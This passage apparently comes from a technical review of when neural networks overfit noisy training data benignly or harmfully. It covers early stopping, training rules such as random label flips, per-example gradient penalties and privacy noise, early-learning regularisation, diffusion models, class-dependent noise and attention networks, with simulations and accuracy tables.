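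Early stopping can still clearly help outside neural networks. *What Interpolators Store and What They Express* (2026) examines boosting, a method that adds many small decision trees, each correcting the errors of those before it. With 1,024 examples and 20% wrong labels, stopping early and scaling down each tree's contribution cut the excess error to a fifth. Because both changes were made together, the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of stopping early. Early stopping also helped on four real data sets with 20% label noise added.

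### What the disagreement is about

The results that favour stopping and those that favour interpolation concern different models and different test data.

| | Model | Test inputs | Lowest test error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Han and colleagues | two layers, learned features | contain noise from training examples | before the network fits wrong labels |
| Montanari and Urbani | two layers, learned features | fresh | long before interpolation |
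| Boncoraglio and Zdeborová, theory | fixed features | fresh | depends on κ |
| Boncoraglio and Zdeborová, experiments | up to 28 layers, learned features | new photographs | after fitting all random labels, in large deep networks |

The theories of two-layer networks agree with the experiments where they overlap, since the two-layer image network did get worse late in training. No theory covers the deep networks. The kernel result proves that interpolation can be the best stopping point even with many wrong labels, so label noise does not always call for early stopping. But a kernel's balance between learning the rule and storing individual examples is fixed before training, whereas a deep network develops its features during training.

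An experiment by Farné and colleagues suggests that deeper networks develop a favourable balance. They trained convolutional networks on 6,144 images of cats, dogs and randomly labelled automobiles, froze all layers except the last, and refitted the last layer with penalties of different strengths. With untrained features, the penalty that gave the lowest test error left the network unable to reproduce many of the automobiles' labels. With the features of a trained two-layer network, this conflict between low test error and fitting the random labels was weaker but still present. With the features of a trained four-layer network, the last layer with the lowest test error still reproduced every random label. Farné and colleagues don't know how training produces such features, and they caution that the experiment doesn't show that depth is the cause.

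## What can change the outcome at the same signal-to-noise ratio?

The training rule, the loss, the task and the structure of the input noise can each change whether a network learns the signal at the same signal-to-noise ratio. Each training step changes the signal coefficient γ by a sum of terms over all n examples, but changes the noise coefficient ρᵢ by a single term from example i. Each term contains the slope sᵢ of the example's loss, the sign of its given label, the slope φ′ of the activation and the squared length of a patch. A method that alters one of these factors can favour either the signal or the noise.

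### Three training rules for weak signals

Three papers show that a small change to gradient descent can help a network learn the signal in two-patch data with correct labels. Huang, Han and colleagues (2025), in *How Does Label Noise Gradient Descent Improve Generalization in the Low SNR*, flip labels at random during training. Meng, Cao and Zou (2023), in *Per-Example Gradient Regularization Improves Learning Signals from Noisy Data*, penalise large gradients of single examples. *Towards Understanding Generalization in DP-GD* studies a method that adds random noise to every weight update to protect privacy. Each paper proves that plain gradient descent fits the training data but predicts badly on new data, and that the modified method predicts well.

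| | Random label flips | Gradient penalty | Privacy noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation | squared ReLU | squared ReLU | power q ≥ 3 for weak responses, then a straight line |
| Signal-to-noise ratio | below about 1/√n | signal patch much shorter than noise patch | between about 1/√n and n^(−1/q) |
| Test error, plain gradient descent | at least 0.24 | at least 1/201 | at least 0.11 |
| Test error, modified rule | at most 2·exp(−Cd/n²) | at most 1 over a power of n | at most 0.01 |

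The bound of 1/201 is weak, since an error of half a percent would satisfy it. The bound of 0.24 is better evidence that plain gradient descent fails with squared ReLU.

### Flipping labels afresh at every step

In the method of Huang and colleagues, all the stored labels are correct. At each step, the algorithm flips each label independently with a small probability p and uses the flipped labels for that step only.

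Plain gradient descent fails on weak signals because the network soon fits every example through its noise, and the slopes sᵢ then become too small for γ to grow. Random label flips during training prevent the slopes from vanishing. With p = 0.1, an example with a margin of 2.20 under its correct label has a slope of 0.1 in an ordinary step and 0.9 in a step with a flipped label, so one flip cancels about nine ordinary steps. The two effects balance at a margin of ln((1 − p)/p), the formula that earlier gave the γ at which fixed wrong labels stall signal learning. Here the balance limits noise memorisation instead. The training loss never becomes small, and γ keeps growing until the signal determines the predictions on new examples.

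The network can fit a fixed wrong label permanently by storing that example's noise, but it can't do this when the label keeps changing. The changing labels also push γ more steadily than ρᵢ. With 1,000 examples and p = 0.1, about 100 labels are flipped at each step, give or take 9, so the flips cause little variation in the push on γ. The push on ρᵢ depends on one example, so it changes direction when that example's label changes.

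This account has a difficulty, because if the average push on every example is zero at a margin of 2.20, the average push on γ should be zero too. The proof avoids this by keeping the noise contributions in a range where ordinary pushes still outweigh flipped ones. A rough calculation, not a published result, suggests that the randomness itself helps. In the paper's simulation, an ordinary step at the balance point raises an example's noise overlap by 1.25%, and a flip lowers it by 11.25%. Nine ordinary steps and one flip multiply the overlap by 1.0125⁹ × 0.8875 ≈ 0.992, so it shrinks slightly even though the percentages add up to zero. Noise memorisation therefore settles just below the balance point, where the average push on γ is still positive.

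By this estimate, the remaining push on γ is proportional to the learning rate. The simulation used a learning rate of 0.5, but the theorem allows only about 0.002 for the same data, ignoring constants and logarithms. The signal may therefore grow faster in the simulation than it would with small steps.

The data came from the squared-ReLU simulation discussed earlier, in which plain gradient descent memorised the noise. With 10% label flips, the training loss oscillated around 0.5 and test accuracy improved steadily. The method is slower, needing roughly 1/(n·SNR²) times as many steps to predict well as plain gradient descent needs to fit the training set.

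Huang and colleagues also trained VGG-16, a 16-layer image network, on 1,000 CIFAR-10 photographs after adding noise to their fine detail. Flipping 20% of the labels at each training step gave higher test accuracy than training without flips at every noise level, and it helped most when the noise was strongest. The original labels were correct, so this experiment doesn't show whether flipping also helps when some labels are wrong from the start.

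### Penalising the gradient of each example

Per-example gradient regularisation adds a term to the training loss:

loss + (λ/2n) · Σᵢ ‖∇ℓᵢ‖²

Here ∇ℓᵢ is the gradient of the loss on example i alone, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. In the early phase with squared ReLU, the update rule implies that the penalty multiplies the growth rate of a filter's overlap with a patch of length L by

1 − λL²/m

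The penalty slightly slows growth along short patches and reverses it along patches whose squared length exceeds m/λ. Meng and colleagues set λ = 1/(σ√d).

In the running example with an SNR of 0.05, m is 10, the noise patches have length 1,000 and the signal has length 50, so λ is 0.001 and m/λ is 10,000. The signal's squared length is 2,500, a quarter of m/λ, so its overlap grows at 75% of its usual rate. The noise's squared length is 1,000,000, which is 100 times m/λ, so its overlap shrinks. This example illustrates the mechanism, but the theorem applies only when the signal is much weaker, with ‖μ‖⁴ far below σ√d.

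In the theorem, the penalty is removed once the signal has a clear lead. Ordinary gradient descent then brings the training loss below any chosen value, and the signal stays ahead for the same reason as in the cubic network.

Penalising the gradient of the whole training set instead of each example's gradient barely reduces memorisation. Because the noise parts of different examples are nearly perpendicular, averaging n gradients divides the squared length of the noise part by about n, which makes the penalty on it small.

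In simulations with 20 examples, d = 400 and ‖μ‖ = 1, test accuracy with the per-example penalty approached 100% at every noise level, with n·SNR² ranging from 5 down to 0.02. Plain training and the whole-set penalty matched this only at the lowest noise level. The per-example penalty also improved the test accuracy of LeNet-5, a small convolutional network, on MNIST digits with added noise.

### Adding noise to the weights

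Differential privacy protects individual training examples by limiting how much any one of them can change the trained model. One way to achieve it is to add Gaussian noise to the gradient at every step, which one might expect to reduce accuracy.

*Towards Understanding Generalization in DP-GD* studies a network whose activation grows as the q-th power of its input up to a small threshold κ, and linearly with slope 1 above it. Below κ, a filter that barely responds to a patch learns very little from it, as in the cubic network. If n·SNR^q is small, plain gradient descent pushes the noise overlaps past κ while the signal overlaps stay near their starting values.

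The added noise perturbs the weights until at least one filter in each class responds to the signal above κ. From then on, φ′ is 1 for that filter and γ grows steadily. The noise overlaps also cross κ, but once φ′ is 1, their advantage over the signal depends on n·SNR² instead of n·SNR^q. The theorem requires n·SNR² to be above a constant, so the signal can keep pace with the noise. For q = 3 and 1,000 examples, the added noise changes the outcome when the SNR is between about 0.03 and 0.1, ignoring constants.

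ReLU has a slope of 1 for every positive response, so a ReLU network should learn the signal in this range without added noise. The noise mainly offsets the disadvantage of an activation that is flat near zero.

In a simulation with 1,000 examples, d = 2,000 and ‖μ‖ = 1, private and plain gradient descent both reached almost 100% test accuracy at σ = 0.1. At σ = 0.5, the private version reached 95% and the plain version 75%. At that noise level, n·SNR² is 2 and n·SNR³ is 0.09, so the data lie between the two thresholds for q = 3.

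The simulation is weak evidence that privacy and accuracy improve together. The paper's privacy lemma bounds the leakage by a parameter that should be small, but with these settings the parameter rises by at least 0.15 per step. The theorem's stopping time is on the order of 1,000 steps, by which point the parameter would be about 150 and the lemma would guarantee almost no privacy.

### A loss that resists fixed wrong labels

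The three training rules address weak signals in correctly labelled data. Early-learning regularisation, which Liu and colleagues introduced alongside their theorem on linear classifiers, addresses wrong training labels. It uses the network's early predictions, which tend to match the true classes.

For each example, the method keeps a target t, a running average of the class probabilities p that the network has predicted so far:

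t ← βt + (1 − β)p

where β is between 0 and 1. The training loss is then

cross-entropy + (λ/n) · Σᵢ log(1 − ⟨pᵢ, tᵢ⟩)

Cross-entropy, the usual classification loss, equals the logistic loss when there are two classes. The new term decreases as the prediction agrees more with the target.

Suppose there are two classes, and both the prediction and the target give the true class probability r. Cross-entropy pushes the output for the true class up by 1 − r if the label is right and down by r if it is wrong. The new term adds an upward push of λ(2r − 1)/2 in both cases.

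| Push on the true class at r = 0.9 and λ = 2.25 | Clean example | Mislabelled example |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | +0.1 | −0.9 |
| New term | +0.9 | +0.9 |
| Total | +1.0 | 0 |

With the new term, the clean examples keep contributing to the gradient after the network has fitted them, and the contribution from the mislabelled ones cancels. The logarithm stops the extra gradient from fading as r approaches 1. Liu and colleagues report that the network overfitted the targets when they used a more standard penalty on the distance between prediction and target.

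If r is below one half in the same formula, the extra push changes sign and reinforces the wrong class. The method therefore relies on the network learning the signal faster than it memorises noise at the start, and it should fail when n·SNR² is so low that the network fits wrong labels from its first steps.

The table shows test accuracy for ResNet-34 on two standard image sets, including CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes. It also shows test accuracy for a pre-trained ResNet-50 on Clothing1M, a set of one million shopping images with an estimated 38.5% of labels wrong.

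| Data and label noise | Cross-entropy | Early-learning regularisation |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 40% random | 81.9% | 89.2% |
| CIFAR-10, 80% random | 53.8% | 73.9% |
| CIFAR-100, 40% random | 48.2% | 68.3% |
| CIFAR-100, 40% class-dependent | 42.7% | 73.3% |
| Clothing1M, real errors | 69.1% | 72.9% |

The gain was much smaller on real labelling errors than on artificial ones. A more elaborate version with two networks, averaged weights and blended training images reached 74.8% accuracy on Clothing1M, which matched the best competing method at the time.

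Two later findings suggest that the method's assumptions may not always hold. According to Yuan and colleagues, image networks fit harmful wrong labels early, so the targets would record those labels as true. The large, deep networks of Boncoraglio and Zdeborová lost little accuracy late in training, so the regulariser would have less of a drop to prevent. The original paper leaves the theory of training with the regulariser as an open problem.

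### Denoising instead of classifying

A diffusion model generates images by removing noise step by step. It learns to do this by predicting the Gaussian noise added to training images. Han, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *On the Feature Learning in Diffusion Models*, compared this task with classification on two-patch data in which the two classes have perpendicular signals. Both networks squared each filter's response.

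The diffusion network turns a patch x into (1/√m) · Σᵣ ⟨wᵣ, x⟩² wᵣ. During training it receives αx + βε, where α and β set the mixture of image and added noise. The part of the loss that drives learning is the inner product between the network's output and ε. For one filter w this is

⟨w, αx + βε⟩² · ⟨w, ε⟩

Expanding the square and averaging over ε removes every term with an odd power of ε and leaves 2αβ · ⟨w, x⟩ · ‖w‖². This increases linearly with the overlap ⟨w, x⟩, and ‖w‖ hardly changes early in training, so a filter receives the same push along x whether or not it already responds to x.

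The signal overlap grows steadily at a rate proportional to ‖μ‖², and the noise overlap at a rate proportional to σ²d/n, so their ratio settles at the order of n·SNR². But in the classifier, the overlaps grow exponentially, as with squared ReLU, so a modest difference in rates becomes a large gap between them.

The theorem for the diffusion network shows that the training path contains a point where the gradient is zero and the ratio of signal overlap to noise overlap is of order n·SNR². The classifier learns the signal, and its noise overlaps become negligible, when n·SNR² is above a certain constant. Below a second, smaller constant, it memorises the noise and its signal overlaps become negligible. These results require d to exceed n⁷m⁵, up to logarithmic factors, and don't cover the quality of generated images.

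Simulations with 30 examples and d = 1,000 matched this description. The classifier learned mostly noise at n·SNR² = 0.75 and mostly signal at 6.75, while the diffusion network learned both at each value. A test on 100 MNIST digits, each joined to a patch of pure noise, gave similar results.

The contrast between diffusion and classification depends partly on the activation function. A ReLU classifier, like a diffusion network, learns signal and noise in a fixed ratio, so the sharp switch between learning signal and memorising noise comes from the squared activation. Comparing a diffusion network with a ReLU classifier would show how much the task contributes.

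### When the input noise depends on the class

All the thresholds so far assume that the input noise ξ is unrelated to the class. *Rethinking Benign Overfitting in Two-Layer Neural Networks* (Xu and Chen, 2025) drops this assumption. In its data, the noise patch of class k is Aₖζ, where ζ is a vector of independent random numbers and the matrix Aₖ determines which directions vary most in that class. The noise still averages to zero, so it contains no fixed pattern that marks the class.

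In the cats and dogs example, the backgrounds of cat photographs might vary mostly in their furniture and those of dog photographs mostly in their vegetation. Although no single sofa identifies a cat, once a network has memorised many sofas and radiators, its "cat" filters will respond more strongly to a new indoor scene than its "dog" filters.

A ratio measures how useful this is for class k compared with class j:

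Γ = nₖ · ‖AₖᵀAₖ‖² / (nⱼ · ‖AₖᵀAⱼ‖²)

Here nₖ is the number of examples in class k, and ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The norm ‖AₖᵀAⱼ‖ is the typical size of the inner product between a noise patch from class k and one from class j. When the classes are the same size and have the same noise, Γ is 1 and memorised noise carries no information about the class.

For a ReLU network, Xu and Chen prove three results about the error on new examples:

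- A strong signal gives a small error on all examples of a class. With identical noise in every class, the condition reduces to the ReLU threshold of Kou and colleagues.
- A large Γ gives a small error on rare examples, even if the signal is weak.
- Overfitting is certain to be harmful only when both the signal and Γ are small.

Simulations with five classes of 100 examples each supported the second result. At high values of Γ, test accuracy was near its best possible value even with almost no signal.

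In the theorem, "rare" examples are those whose noise patch produces an unusually strong response in the filters of their own class. Because this definition depends on the trained network's response, the result doesn't automatically apply to images that look unusual to a person.

Xu and Chen therefore scored real images by how much each one contributes to the variation within its class. High-scoring MNIST digits were scrawled, and high-scoring CIFAR-10 photographs were hard to recognise. Removing high-scoring images before training reduced test accuracy more than removing low-scoring ones. This fits the theory, but an unusual image may differ in its signal as well as its noise, and the experiment can't separate the two effects.

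The theorem also gives a weaker guarantee for a class when other classes grow, because nⱼ is in the denominator of Γ. The paper uses this to explain why adding examples to a large class can hurt a small one, but a looser upper bound on the error doesn't prove that the error itself rises.

If real backgrounds differ between classes in this way, the two-patch model overstates the harm of memorisation, because part of what it treats as useless noise would be a faint signal that no single direction captures.

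### Attention and deeper networks

The n·SNR² threshold also holds in simple transformers, which use attention to weight the patches of an input before combining them. *Understanding Generalization in Transformers* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) analyses one attention layer followed by a trainable linear layer. Overfitting is benign when n·SNR² is above a constant and harmful when SNR is below about 1/√n. In the harmful case, the test loss is at least 0.48 with correct labels.

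Learning the signal takes time proportional to 1/‖μ‖², and learning the noise takes time proportional to n/(σ²d), up to logarithms. The threshold depends on n·SNR² because that is the noise-learning time divided by the signal-learning time.

The theorems allow flipped labels at any rate p below one half without changing the form of the threshold. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the paper defines the data so that each input's signal matches its given label, not its true class. Read literally, this definition removes the conflict between clean and mislabelled examples.

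*Benign Overfitting in Adversarial Training for Vision Transformers* shows that the training method can raise the requirement in a similar network. Adversarial training alters every input to increase the loss as much as possible, within a budget τ per patch. When τ is below about ‖μ‖ divided by a logarithm, the condition is again that n·SNR² exceeds a constant. For larger τ, up to the order of ‖μ‖, the changes cancel the difference between signal and noise in the attention layer. The attention weights then stay nearly uniform, the network behaves like a linear model, and the condition becomes that n·SNR² exceeds a constant times 1/ε, where ε is the target training loss. Both conditions are sufficient for good predictions, but the theorem doesn't show that training fails when they aren't met.

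For deeper networks, the evidence is experimental. Huang and colleagues trained a three-layer ReLU network on two-patch data with n·SNR² = 0.1. Random label flips again increased signal learning relative to memorisation and gave better test accuracy than plain gradient descent. They tested only one setting, which isn't enough to locate a threshold.

Depth may also change the outcome on the same data. In the photograph experiments of Boncoraglio and Zdeborová, described earlier, the larger, deeper networks lost less accuracy late in training than the two-layer ones. Photographs have no known μ or σ, so these experiments cannot show whether depth moves the threshold or changes its form.
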